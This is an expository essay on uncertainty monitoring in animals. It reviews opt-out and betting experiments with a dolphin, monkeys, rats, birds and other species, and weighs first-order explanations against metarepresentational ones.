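# Uncertainty Monitoring in Animals and Its First-Order Explanations

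## What the experiments test and what is disputed

To study uncertainty monitoring, comparative psychologists usually give an animal a test of perception or memory, make some of the trials very hard, and let the animal skip any trial. Dolphins, monkeys and rats tend to skip trials they would probably have got wrong. People who do the same often explain that they weren't sure, but animals can't explain their choices, so researchers have only the behaviour to go on. Since the mid-1990s they have argued over whether it shows that an animal knows when it does not know. *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with a species of bird.

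J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin called Natua had to touch one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. A third paddle let Natua skip the tone and go on to an easy one. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that these skips peaked at about 2,085 hertz. The correct answer at that pitch is "low", but the tone is only a small fraction of a semitone below the high one, and Natua could not reliably tell them apart. Skipping a trial in this way is an opt-out response, also called an uncertainty, escape or decline response.

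Natua's touch of the third paddle fits two descriptions. The dolphin may have noticed something about the tone and the paddles, namely that the tone was hard to tell from the high tone and that answering would probably fail. Or it may have noticed that it was uncertain, which is a fact about itself. Neither description assumes that a dolphin thinks in sentences. Either state could send the dolphin to the third paddle on the same trials.

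A first-order state is about the world, for example about a stimulus, an action or the action's likely payoff. A metarepresentation is a representation of a mental state, such as one's own uncertainty. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), Carruthers and Williams, a philosopher and a psychologist who favour the first-order reading, illustrate the difference with a pair of lines. The thought "The left-hand line is longer" is about the lines, while "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is about the thinker's own state. They do not think an animal needs a concept of uncertainty to have a metarepresentation. It must represent its uncertainty, but it could do so without thinking of it as uncertainty, just as someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks that it might be dangerous can be thinking about a bear without thinking of it as a bear. The animal might also sense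 its uncertainty, much as one sees a colour.

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognition. Researchers dispute whether it requires metarepresentation, and some of the disagreement arises because people have already settled that point in their definitions. Carruthers and Williams use the standard definition from research on humans, "thought about thought". In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that starting this way turns a theory into a matter of definition. She prefers to define metacognition by what it does, which leaves room for a kind that works without concepts of mental states. Her objection seems fair, but we also cannot find out whether animals represent their own uncertainty by adopting a definition that doesn't require them to.

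### Control without representation

Carruthers and Williams think the words "monitor" and "control" have misled people by suggesting that one process represents another. A process can be above another in a hierarchy, and direct it, without representing it.

Attention is their plainest example. It controls perception by sharpening one thing at the expense of another, yet psychologists do not class it as thinking about perception. Monitoring can also be directed at the world rather than at mental states. The brain has a system that checks what unattended percepts and memories active in the background are about, and draws attention to anything that matters enough. If a person half-hears a crash in the kitchen, the system can respond to the crash without registering that there is an auditory percept of it.

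The same distinction applies to memory tests. A person might describe their strategy by saying, "If I could recall what was on the screen, I took the test," which is a report about remembering. But Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, proposes that the strategy itself can run on a simpler rule: take the test only if such-and-such was on the screen, and otherwise decline. A memory image fills in the such-and-such. The rule is about the screen rather than memory, although only a creature with memory can use it.

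Perner and Dienes argue in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?* that if monitoring and control were enough for metacognition, nearly everything an animal does would involve it. Even reaching for an object would qualify. On a common model of movement, the brain predicts where the hand should be at each moment, compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and corrects the error, so one process monitors another. They add Carruthers's example of a cat that gauges a gap before jumping, and ask how mountain goats could climb so well almost from birth if such judgements required metacognition. They had not yet seen a definition in terms of monitoring and control that excluded such cases.

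Defining a metarepresentation as "a representation of a representation" does not avoid this problem either. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* (Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa, 2025) shows why with artificial neural networks. Suppose one stage of a network turns an input x into y = f(x), and the next stage turns y into z = g(y). Then z represents y, which represents x. But z is also equal to g(f(x)), so it is just another representation of x. By this definition, every layer after the first would hold metarepresentations.

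Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Someone who holds the first-order view could accept this claim, so the consensus does not show that the field rejects that view.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

The psychologist Josef Perner frames the issue as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An animal that doesn't know the answer to a test is ignorant, and it may act differently for that reason alone. In *Metacognition of Ignorance* (2011), Perner asks why it should also need a state with the content "I am ignorant".

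Perner and Dienes give the example of a meeting. Predicting whether a colleague will come requires knowing whether the colleague knows about it, so a correct prediction is some evidence of metarepresentation. To predict whether they will go themselves, people only need to know about the meeting, and knowing that they know does not help. Perner and Dienes apply this point to an experiment in which chimpanzees and young children could peek into several tubes before choosing the one with a reward inside. Both peeked more often when they had not seen which tube the experimenter baited. Lacking the information leads them to look and having it leads them to choose, so the behaviour does not require them to know that they do not know. The argument leaves open whether chimpanzees have this knowledge anyway.

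Smith and colleagues think that a stimulus at the limit of perception is a special case. The dolphin Natua can hardly have learned "2,085 hertz" as a third kind of tone between high and low, since no known auditory system could pick out such a narrow class from tones heard about a minute apart. They compare Natua to someone in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. People in that position say "I don't know if the phone is ringing" rather than reporting a maybe-a-phone type of stimulus. Smith and colleagues argue that the "I" means the psychology is no longer about stimuli and responses.

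The argument is a good one against the view that the animal has learned a third category of tone, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the animal's thought includes an "I". A person can turn off the water while wondering only whether the phone is ringing, and say "I don't know" only when somebody asks. The animal could also judge that a trial is difficult, which involves neither a learned pitch class nor self-awareness. Langland-Hassan calls this "Perner's Challenge" in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*. A trial's difficulty depends on the animal taking it, but the judgment can still be about the trial, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though how hot it feels depends on the person in it.

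Langland-Hassan also offers the other side a reply, which is that difficulty is connected with self-knowledge in a way that heat is not. A person can follow the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", and so get from a judgement about the question to a belief about their own mind. An animal that detects difficulty would then have a working part of human self-knowledge, even if it lacks the concepts needed for the last step. The experiments would still be interesting for this reason, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that the tests themselves require only a first-order judgement.

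### Noisy perception and the two behavioural criteria

To say more exactly what an animal could be responding to, researchers use signal detection theory, a model of decisions that rest on noisy evidence. The same tone does not have the same effect on the ear and brain every time. Each presentation produces an internal value x, which is the strength of the stimulus, μ, plus random noise, ε:

x = μ + ε, where ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

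*The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* starts from this equation. If a researcher plays one tone many times, the internal values form a bell curve centred on μ. The animal compares x with a decision boundary and answers "high" if x is above it and "low" if below. The curves for two tones overlap, and the animal answers wrongly whenever noise puts x on the wrong side of the boundary.

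*Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* gives an example with two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With σ = 1, the boundary at 0 and the centres at −1 and +1, about 16% of answers are wrong. Moving the centres to −0.25 and +0.25 makes the tones harder to tell apart and raises the error rate to about 40%.

The internal value also carries information about the single trial. With centres at −1 and +1, and both tones equally common, the probability that an answer is correct is

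1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)),

where |x| is the distance from the boundary. At a distance of 0.1 this comes to 55%, and at 1.5 it comes to 95%. The same tone can produce either value on different occasions. *Modality independent or modality specific?* describes a family of models in which confidence simply reflects this distance.

Suppose x is positive, so the animal leans towards "high". The formula then gives both the probability that the tone was high and the probability that the answer "high" is correct. The two probabilities are equal, but the first is about the tone and the second is about the animal's own answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of the human research, Fleming (2024) describes this as the difference between uncertainty in a world-centred and in a self-centred frame of reference, and reserves the word "confidence" for the self-centred kind. Similarly, a patient at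 the optician who sees blurred letters attributes the blur to their own eyes rather than to the letters.

Even the self-centred number may not be a metarepresentation. A representation that touching a paddle will probably bring no reward is first-order, because it is about an action and its payoff. Kanai and colleagues have a related doubt about confidence scores in general. Many neural networks that classify things end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. This gives a confidence estimate, but nothing indicates that the estimate is about the network's own states.

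Against this background one can see what the standard evidence consists of. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Inman and Shettleworth, and it has two parts:

- Opt-outs should become more frequent as the test gets harder.
- The animal should be more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced trials, where opting out is not available, at the same level of difficulty. This is the chosen-forced advantage, and it should grow as the test gets harder.

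An animal could meet the first criterion by learning to skip every tone close to 2,100 hertz. The second criterion requires the animal to be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take. Suppose that on 100 equally hard trials a monkey remembers the answer on 40 and guesses between two options on the other 60. If it has to take them all, it gets about 70 right. If it can skip, and skips 30 of the trials on which it would have guessed, it gets about 55 right out of 70, or 79%. If it skipped 30 trials at random, its accuracy would stay at about 70%. So the monkey must be using something that varies among equally hard trials and is correlated with being right. Inman and Shettleworth took the chosen-forced advantage as a sign that an animal knows when it does not know, and they wanted the animal to choose before the test appeared.

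The internal value x fits this description, though. It varies while the tone stays the same, correlates with being right, and represents the tone. Crystal and Foote, whose own rats had met both criteria, came to accept that simple models without metacognition could meet them too. Under Hampton's different definition, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, an animal shows metacognition if its success on a task varies and a second behaviour, such as skipping, tracks that success. Natua meets this definition, but it names no mechanism, so it leaves open what the dolphin was responding to.

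### Association, metarepresentation and consciousness

Researchers have often conflated three questions about opt-outs. One is whether the animal learned to opt out by association, with past rewards and penalties linking the response to certain stimuli. For years, the main criticism was that it had. Perner suggested a very simple version, in which the animal acquires a general habit of pressing the opt-out key and departs from it only when a stimulus triggers a stronger response. Smith and colleagues now consider the associative debate largely over, and Subias and colleagues report agreement that simple associative learning cannot fully explain what primates do.

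Evidence against an explanation based on association does not settle whether the behaviour involves metarepresentation. Carruthers accepts that evidence and grants that monkeys make flexible decisions using attention and working memory, but he finds nothing in the results to show that monkeys represent their own minds. An account based on association could also be true of an animal that does monitor itself. Hampton notes that if an animal can perceive some of its own cognitive states, there is no reason to expect those states to follow special rules of learning. A monkey might learn to skip when its memory is weak just as it would learn to skip when a light comes on.

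The remaining question is whether any of this is conscious. Comstock (2019) argues that it must be, because it makes no sense to think about one's own thinking without being conscious of who is doing it. Hampton is more cautious and allows that introspection might not require consciousness, even though the two are closely linked in people. Even if Comstock is right that metarepresentation requires consciousness, an animal can be conscious without metarepresentation. It can consciously hear a tone, and perhaps feel bad about its prospects, without representing its own hearing or doubt.

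First-order explanations address the question of metarepresentation. They hold that the state that leads a dolphin to press the third paddle and opt out need not be about the dolphin's own mind. They are compatible with the dolphin reasoning flexibly and feeling a good deal at the paddle.

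## Declining a hard trial in perception and memory tests

### Pitch and pixel density

The 1995 experiment with Natua tested for the dolphin's threshold, the smallest difference in pitch it could hear. Touching the correct paddle, "high" or "low", earned food, and touching the wrong one brought a timeout, during which Natua could earn nothing. Touching the third paddle earned no food.

For tones well below 2,100 hertz, Natua mostly touched "low". As the tones got closer to 2,100 hertz, it increasingly touched "high", even though "low" was still the right answer. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that Natua declined most often around the pitch where the two answers were equally common and it was therefore at chance. Closer still to 2,100 hertz, it mostly answered "high" and so was usually wrong when it answered, yet it declined less. Presumably those tones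 sounded just like the high one. Natua's declines therefore depended on how the tones sounded to it rather than on how often it got them wrong, as one would expect if it declined whenever the internal value x fell near the decision boundary.

Natua also slowed down and wavered on hard trials, whereas on easy ones it swam to the paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. The researchers scored this hesitation for each pitch, and it was greatest around the tones Natua declined most often. The psychologist Edward Tolman had described similar behaviour in 1927 as "lookings and runnings back and forth", and thought that behaviourists could use it to define consciousness in animals.

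The hesitation is good evidence that something in Natua changed near its threshold. It also gives a sceptic another explanation for the declines, since Natua could have learned to touch the third paddle whenever its swimming slowed. Hesitation is a public cue, which an observer could also see, unlike a private cue such as the strength of a memory.

Smith's group next tested monkeys, using vision instead of hearing. In a sparse-dense task, the subject sees a box of randomly lit pixels and judges whether it is sparse or dense. In *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, Smith, Shields and colleagues (1997) gave two rhesus monkeys and some people a task of this sort and let them escape into an easier trial. With a threshold procedure, which concentrates on trials near the limit of what the subject can tell apart, the people mostly escaped the trials that left them unsure, and both monkeys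 did likewise. With a fixed set of stimuli, some people still did this, but one escaped rarely and gained little by it. The two monkeys differed in the same way.

The person who rarely opted out may have been able to tell when they were unsure but preferred to guess. Likewise, an animal that seldom opts out may still be able to monitor its uncertainty. Two monkeys are too few to show which pattern is typical of the species.

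A monkey in a sparse-dense task could also learn a third category of box, "medium", and decline whenever it saw one. Wendy Shields and colleagues tried to prevent this in 1997 with a same-different task. Each trial showed two rectangles of lit pixels, and the monkey reported whether their densities were the same or different. The researchers adjusted the difference according to how well the monkey had been doing, and mixed trials at several overall densities so that no single density went with one answer. Two monkeys declined most often at the border between "same" and "different", and so did six people. Smith and colleagues report that the response profiles of the two species correlated at 0.98.

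They conclude that no simple stimulus could have triggered these declines, because a trial's difficulty depended on a relation between two rectangles. That seems right, but the relation is still a fact about the rectangles, and "these two are nearly the same" is a first-order thought. The correlation may also be less impressive than it looks. Anyone who can do the task at all will answer "different" when the difference is large and "same" when there is none, so if the profiles include those answers, much of the agreement comes from the task itself.

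### Rats judging the length of a noise

When the dolphin and the monkeys declined a trial, they got only an easier one. In their 2007 experiment, Foote and Crystal rewarded rats with food for declining.

A rat heard a burst of noise that lasted one of eight durations, from 2 to 8 seconds. It then poked its nose into one of two lit holes, either to take a test on the duration or to decline it. In the test, the rat had to press one lever for the four shortest durations and another for the four longest. A correct press earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. On a third of the trials, called forced trials, only the hole that started the test lit up, so the rat could not decline.

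The hardest noises to judge were those near the middle of the range as a rat perceives it. Animals tend to judge durations by their ratio, so this middle is probably closer to 4 seconds, which is twice 2 and half of 8, than to 5. Crystal and Foote show results from three rats, which declined these noises more often than very short or very long ones. Their accuracy fell as the noises got harder to judge, and it fell further on forced trials than on trials they had chosen to take. One rat declined no more than about a fifth of even the hardest tests, while the other two declined a much larger share.

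The rewards make this behaviour slightly puzzling. If a rat presses the correct lever with probability p, taking the test earns an average of 6p pellets, and declining earns 3. The two are equal at p = 0.5, which is what a rat gets by guessing between two levers, so declining earned more pellets on average only if the rat was doing worse than chance. It replaced a gamble between six pellets and none with a certain three. Rats that decline hard tests presumably dislike the gamble, and they also need some way to tell which tests will be gambles.

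Inman and Shettleworth wanted the animal to choose whether to take the test before the test appeared. In one sense Foote and Crystal's rats did this, since they chose before they could press a lever, but they had already heard the noise. By the time the holes lit up, a rat could have classified the noise as short or long, and it could also have learned to decline after a noise of about 4 seconds. In a perception test the animal has to judge the stimulus itself, so it can't choose whether to take the test until it has perceived that stimulus.

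### Memory for a list of pictures

A memory test lets the experimenter keep the stimuli the same and vary how well the animal remembers them. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes one from 1998. A monkey saw four pictures in a row, for about a second each, and then a fifth, called the probe. It could report that the probe had been in the list ("there") or had not ("not there"), or it could decline the trial. A wrong answer brought a long timeout.

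People and monkeys both tend to remember the first and last items of a list better than the ones in between. A monkey called Baker was more accurate on the first and last items, and declined most often when the probe came from the positions it remembered worst. Ten people took a similar test and were explicitly told to decline when they couldn't remember. They too declined most often on the positions they remembered worst.

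Baker could not have chosen a response from the identity of the picture alone, because the researchers reused the same pictures. Each picture was in the list on some trials and not on others, so each answer to it had sometimes been rewarded and sometimes not. Smith therefore thinks that Baker must have responded to something like the strength of the memory trace that the probe activated. A strong trace would lead Baker to answer "there", a very weak one to answer "not there", and one in between to decline the trial.

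On this account, Baker declined when the probe picture was neither clearly familiar nor clearly new, and it could have treated that as a fact about the picture. Having no memory of the picture would instead have been a good reason to answer "not there". Smith allows that theorists could reasonably disagree about whether declining in this way counts as metamemory (metacognition about one's own memory).

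Baker could also see the probe when it chose, so declining was a concurrent judgement (made while the test is visible) rather than a prospective one (made before the test appears).

### Choosing before the test appears

In 2001 Robert Hampton published a test of prospective judgement under the title *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. Each day two monkeys worked with a set of four clip-art images on a touchscreen. Crystal and Foote set out the steps of a trial:

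1. The monkey saw one of the images, the sample.
2. The image disappeared and a delay followed. In the experiment that varied the delay, it lasted 12.5, 25, 50, 100 or 200 seconds.
3. On two thirds of the trials, the screen then offered a choice between taking the memory test and declining it. On the other third, the monkey could only take it.
4. If the monkey took the test, it had to pick out the sample from among the distracter images. A correct choice earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. If it declined, it got an ordinary primate pellet, which it liked less than a peanut but was sure to receive.

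A monkey that had forgotten the sample had only about a one-in-four chance of picking it out. If it declined the test, it gave up that chance of a peanut for a guaranteed pellet, so it had a better reason to decline than Foote and Crystal's rats did.

Crystal and Foote reproduce one monkey's results across the five delays. The monkey declined more often as the delay grew. It was also more accurate on tests it chose to take than on forced tests, and the gap was widest at the long delays, where accuracy on forced tests was worst. So this monkey met both standard criteria.

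The timing of the choice matters because the test display contains many cues an animal could use instead of its memory. If the images had been on the screen together with the option to decline, the monkey could have looked them over and touched the decline symbol because no image attracted it more strongly. This explanation, called response competition, doesn't require the monkey to detect any uncertainty. The monkey could also have started to reach for one image, switched to another, and learned to decline after such false starts, or it could have learned that certain images are easy to confuse.

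Hampton's monkeys could do none of this, because there were no test images on the screen when they chose. They saw the same two options whether or not they remembered the sample. Subias and colleagues therefore list having animals choose before the test as one of the main ways to control for response competition, and report that apes and several groups of macaques have succeeded when tested this way.

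The monkey could also have declined because it could tell that a long time had passed. That would explain why declines rose with the delay, but not why the monkey was more accurate on chosen trials than on forced trials with the same delay. The strength of its memory would explain this difference, but so might a record of its own behaviour, such as whether it had been looking at the screen when the sample appeared.

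Hampton also ran occasional control trials that were otherwise normal but had no sample. If the monkeys had been relying on the length of the delay, or on some habit they had picked up while waiting, they should have declined these trials at the usual rate. Both monkeys declined them more often. This is good evidence that the presence of a memory mattered, but weaker evidence that the monkeys represented the memory as a memory, because a trial without a sample also differs in what the monkey sees. Carruthers's rule, to take the test only if such-and-such was on the screen, would also lead a monkey to decline when nothing had appeared.

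Crystal and Foote doubt that memory makes as much difference as it seems to. A memory trace fades with time, and they treat its strength as one more quantity that can be high or low, like the pitch of a tone. They apply the same simple model to Hampton's monkey that they accept for their own rats. Smith and colleagues find it careless to call everything a stimulus, and think that responding to the dimness of a memory is profoundly different from responding to an unpleasant sound. Hampton's procedure can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that the animal used something it carried from the earlier part of the trial, which both sides accept.

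### Few animals, long training and weak results in pigeons

These results rest on one dolphin, a handful of monkeys and three rats. Such small samples are less of a problem than they would be in a drug trial, because each animal completes many trials and can serve as its own comparison. Testing three rats can show that a rat is able to do something, but not how many rats would do it, and the differences between the two monkeys in the 1997 study suggest that some animals may well not.

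Training is a more serious worry. Subias and colleagues list intensive training as a drawback of the opt-out method, along with the risk that the animal learns which cues go with failure. Long practice with immediate rewards and timeouts adds to that risk because it gives the animal many chances to learn those cues. Researchers have since tried to rule out this kind of learning, for example by testing trained animals on new tasks.

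Pigeons given the same kind of opportunity did worse. Inman and Shettleworth developed their two criteria in a study of pigeons, but neither their birds nor those in later studies met them reliably. Reviewing this work, Loconsole and colleagues note that some pigeons, bantams and large-billed crows have done well at retrospective judgements, which come after the animal has answered, but that the same birds failed when they had to judge before the test.

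The failures bear on whether associative learning alone can explain opting out. Pigeons are very good at learning which stimuli lead to food, so if opting out took no more than that, they ought to do it as well as monkeys. Subias and colleagues note that researchers have used the mixed results across species to argue against non-metacognitive explanations. They also report the reply that species differ in cognitive style and laboratories in method. The reply has some merit, because a pigeon that never opts out may simply not mind losing.

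A 2023 meta-analysis, *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, gives a more favourable picture. It covers eleven papers on pigeons, rats, crows and honeybees that used a standard opt-out task, and excludes the dolphin study because it had only one subject, too few to analyse. The researchers calculated two measures for each animal. The first was the chosen-forced advantage, averaged over all levels of difficulty. The second, which they called the opt-out rate, was the share of trials the animal declined at the hardest level minus the share it declined at the easiest.

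The pooled chosen-forced advantage was 0.060, or six percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.092). The pooled opt-out rate was 0.297 (0.154 to 0.440), meaning that the animals declined about 30 percentage points more of the hardest trials than of the easiest. The team also averaged the two measures into a composite score, which was positive in every study except Inman and Shettleworth's, and concluded that these species can monitor uncertainty.

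The composite score makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of the score comes from the opt-out rate, the less demanding of the two measures. The average effect on the chosen-forced advantage is small. Averaging over all difficulty levels probably reduces it, since even an animal that monitors itself perfectly gains little by skipping easy trials. The estimate is also very uncertain. More than 90% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so an average of six points may not describe any particular species or task well.

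The team found little that explained these differences. Species had no significant effect. The chosen-forced advantage depended somewhat on whether the task tested memory or perception, and the opt-out rate depended somewhat on whether the animal opted out before or after the test, but neither factor affected the composite score. The team found no clear sign of publication bias, but with eleven studies such checks can easily miss a problem. They also left out two unpublished studies, one on pigeons and one on rats, because they could not get the data.

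The scores also showed no significant relation to brain weight or number of neurons, though a relation would have been hard to detect with only four species. The team suggests that simple neural circuits shared by many species might be enough for this ability. If honeybees do pass the opt-out test, perhaps they know when they do not know, or perhaps the test is too easy to pass without such knowledge.

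### Eurasian jays

Loconsole and colleagues used more animals than most of the founding experiments did, and trained them much less. They began with nine Eurasian jays, two of which lost interest. The birds had already shown in other studies that they could keep track of hidden food.

In training, a jay watched the experimenter put food under one of two cups and then lifted a cup to get it. Red cups always held the bird's favourite food, usually a waxworm, and blue cups always held its second favourite, usually cheese. Training ended after 48 successful trials. In the test, the jay saw the experimenter put a piece of the second-favourite food under a single blue cup and the favourite under one of two red cups. The experimenter then shuffled the red cups, either once (an easy trial) or three to four times (a hard one). The bird could lift only one of the three cups, so by lifting the blue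 one it opted out of the trial for a small, sure reward. Each jay did 44 easy and 44 hard trials over 10 to 14 days.

| Jay | Correct when it took an easy trial | Correct when it took a hard trial | Opted out, easy | Opted out, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolcinea | 95% | 83% | 7% | 73% |
| Jaylo | 86% | 82% | 38% | 75% |
| Poe | 76% | 80% | 16% | 71% |
| Chinook | 88% | 64% | 7% | 43% |
| Homer | 90% | 42% | 16% | 34% |
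| Stuka | 88% | 34% | 11% | 37% |
| Godot | 85% | 40% | 12% | 14% |

Loconsole and colleagues conclude that three of the seven jays, Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe, gave strong evidence of uncertainty monitoring, because they opted out of significantly more than half of the hard trials and performed well above chance on the hard trials they took.

Half is an odd standard for opting out. An animal can monitor its uncertainty without declining most of the hard trials, and Hampton's monkey and the rats were not held to that standard. The test should be whether a bird opts out more often when the trial is harder. Six of the seven jays did, and each of them at least roughly doubled its rate, while Godot's rate hardly changed.

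The jays' accuracy is harder to interpret because the blue cup was on the table in every trial. Without forced trials, one can't work out a chosen-forced advantage. A bird that is good at following cups will be right most of the time on any selection of hard trials, even if it picks them at random. So the three birds could have been above chance on the hard trials they took even if they had merely learned to avoid long shuffles, contrary to what Loconsole and colleagues argue.

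Dolcinea took only 12 of its 44 hard trials and got 10 right. If it would have been guessing on the other 32, it would have got about 16 right, and its accuracy with no blue cup would have been about 59%. That would mean it was picking its trials very well. If it could follow the cups equally well on all 44, its accuracy would have been about 83% with or without the blue cup, and it was turning down waxworms that it could usually have found. The results fit both possibilities. Jaylo took even fewer hard trials, getting 9 right out of 11.

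Loconsole and colleagues also present their result as filling the gap left by birds that failed at prospective judgements, but the jays chose with all three cups in front of them, which makes this a concurrent judgement. A jay that had lost track of the food might not have been drawn to either red cup and might have chosen the blue one by default, as in response competition.

Godot, Homer and Stuka got fewer than half of their hard trials right but still took most of them. Loconsole and colleagues think it unlikely that these birds lack an ability that other jays have. They suggest that some jays are bolder or less patient than others, or cared less about losing because they also got food outside the experiment. Any of these could be true, but the same factors could also explain why Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe opted out so often, since a cautious bird that sees a long shuffle has reason to take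 the cheese whether or not it has lost track of the waxworm.

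## Betting on an answer and waiting for the reward

When a jay lifted the blue cup, researchers could not tell whether it could have found the waxworm. All opt-out tasks have this drawback, because an animal cannot both answer and decline on the same trial. An animal may also decline when its attention or motivation is low, as Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. It would have done badly at those times anyway, so it could show a chosen-forced advantage without having assessed any particular answer.

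In a betting task, the animal answers on every trial and also wagers by choosing between a risky and a safe payoff. If the wager comes after the answer, response competition can't explain it, because the animal has already answered and the possible answers have gone from the screen. The two betting symbols are the same after right and wrong answers, so an animal that bets higher after right answers must be using something left over from answering. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, agree that separating the bet from the answer excludes response competition, but add that an animal could still use a learned cue, such as how quickly it answered.

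### Betting with tokens

Several later studies with monkeys use a betting task from *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006; published in a journal in 2007). In the memory version, a rhesus monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine pictures together, and had to touch the only one of the nine that had been in the series. Before finding out whether it was right, the monkey chose between two icons. The risky icon won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while the safe icon won one token either way. The monkey could exchange its tokens for food.

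If the monkey has a probability p of being right, the risky bet earns an average of

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens,

and the safe bet earns 1. The risky bet is therefore better when p is above 2/3. Suppose a monkey is right half the time. If it always takes the risk it earns nothing on average, and if it always plays safe it earns one token per trial. If it could tell perfectly which of its answers were right, it would earn two.

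The monkeys took the risk more often after right answers than after wrong ones. *Metacognition in Humans and Animals*, a 2009 review, cites this, along with opting out, as evidence that animals can tell what they know from what they don't.

To bet well, a monkey needs some estimate of whether p is above 2/3. As with Natua's tones, an estimate about the stimulus is enough, since the chance that the picture was in the series is also the chance of winning the risky bet. So betting after the answer removes response competition, but a first-order estimate can still explain the bets. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, which gave people a version of the same task, distinguishes the accuracy of someone's strategic behaviour, which is strictly what the task measures, from the accuracy of their judgements about themselves, which a verbal confidence rating measures.

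The transfer results are more impressive than the bets alone. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual tasks, such as picking the longest of several lines. When Kornell and colleagues moved them to a new perceptual task and then to the memory test, their bets matched their accuracy immediately. A monkey that had only learned to take the risk after touching a very long line would have had no basis for betting on a set of photographs, so the monkeys must have been using something the tasks had in common.

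One candidate is the speed or ease of answering, which could serve as a cue in any task. Another is the degree of belief itself. "This line is the longest" and "this picture was in the series" have different contents, but an animal can believe either one strongly or weakly, and it may have learned to take the risk when its belief is strong. It is hard to say whether this counts as metarepresentation. The strength of a belief is a fact about the believer, so a bet that depends on it depends on something mental. But people often act more boldly on strong beliefs without thinking about how strong those beliefs are.

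In a second experiment, the monkeys learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Kornell and colleagues describe this as seeking knowledge "on a need to know basis". This result seems weaker evidence than the transfer, because a monkey that has no idea what to touch next has no better option than to ask, just as the chimpanzees that hadn't seen the baiting had no better option than to look into the tubes.

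### Bets made with the eyes

Middlebrooks (2011), in the thesis *Neuronal correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex*, found the earlier betting results compelling but thought the tasks left open other explanations, such as a monkey betting high whenever a trial looked easy. The thesis includes a simpler task, first published in Middlebrooks and Sommer (2011), *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*, in which two rhesus monkeys answered and bet by moving their eyes.

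The monkey looked at a spot in the middle of the screen while a target appeared at one of four places. After 17 to 67 milliseconds, masks covered all four, and the monkey had to look at the place where the target had been. It got no feedback before betting. It looked back at the centre, two betting symbols appeared, and it chose one by looking at it. It then received a reward or a timeout. The monkey earned most by betting high after correct decisions and low after wrong ones.

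The longer the masks took to appear, the more often the monkeys were right and the more often they bet high. They could have produced this pattern just by noticing when the masks came. Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012), in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, therefore looked at each delay separately, using data from 332 sessions. They measured how well bets matched decisions with a phi correlation, which is 0 for random betting and 1 if every bet fits its decision. It averaged 0.57 for one monkey and 0.45 for the other, and stayed about the same at every delay. If a monkey were right half the time and bet high half the time, these values would mean that about 79% and 73% of bets fitted the decision.

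The monkeys' reaction times don't explain the bets either. Among correct decisions, the eye movements that preceded high bets took about as long to start as those that preceded low bets, and the same was true among wrong decisions. This is a better control than most opt-out experiments have, because it directly tests a public cue, the animal's own hesitation, that could also explain Natua's responses.

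The remaining explanation is something private to the monkey that varied between trials with identical displays. Middlebrooks and Sommer conclude that the monkeys kept track of their decisions. Their diagram of the task labels the first stage "Where was the red target?" and the second "Did I make the correct decision?", but the second label could just as well have been "Was the red target where I looked?". Even with the same delay before the masks, the monkey will sometimes see the target well and sometimes poorly, and a good view makes both a correct decision and a high bet more likely.

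The monkeys needed a few weeks to learn to bet this way, which isn't surprising, since nothing about a betting symbol indicates what reward it brings. Over ten sessions, one monkey's bets changed from random to dependent on its decisions. The monkeys learned from reward which private signal to use, so the experiment is better evidence of which signals they had than of how they interpreted them.

### Confidence in pictures that are easy to see

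A monkey can also bet before it answers. In *Retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments in rhesus macaques* (2014), Morgan, Kornell and colleagues used the token task with bets made before answering and bets made after. A monkey that bets before answering can't base its bet on how quickly it answered. Ferrigno and colleagues report that monkeys in these token studies tended to bet high more often on trials they got right.

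Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon used both kinds of bet in *A metacognitive illusion in monkeys* (2017), but they were interested in the monkeys' mistakes. They borrowed the idea from a 2008 study by Rhodes and Castel, who showed people a list of words, some in large print and some in small, and asked how likely they were to remember each one. People expected to remember the large words better, but they did not.

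The monkeys saw a line drawing and later had to find it among four. As before, a high bet won or lost three tokens, and a low bet always won one. On half of the trials the drawings were black on white and easy to see, and on the other half they were light grey on white. The monkeys were equally accurate with both, but they bet high slightly more often on the black drawings.

Ferrigno and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the monkeys weren't simply doing what reward had taught them, because basing their bets on contrast lost them tokens.

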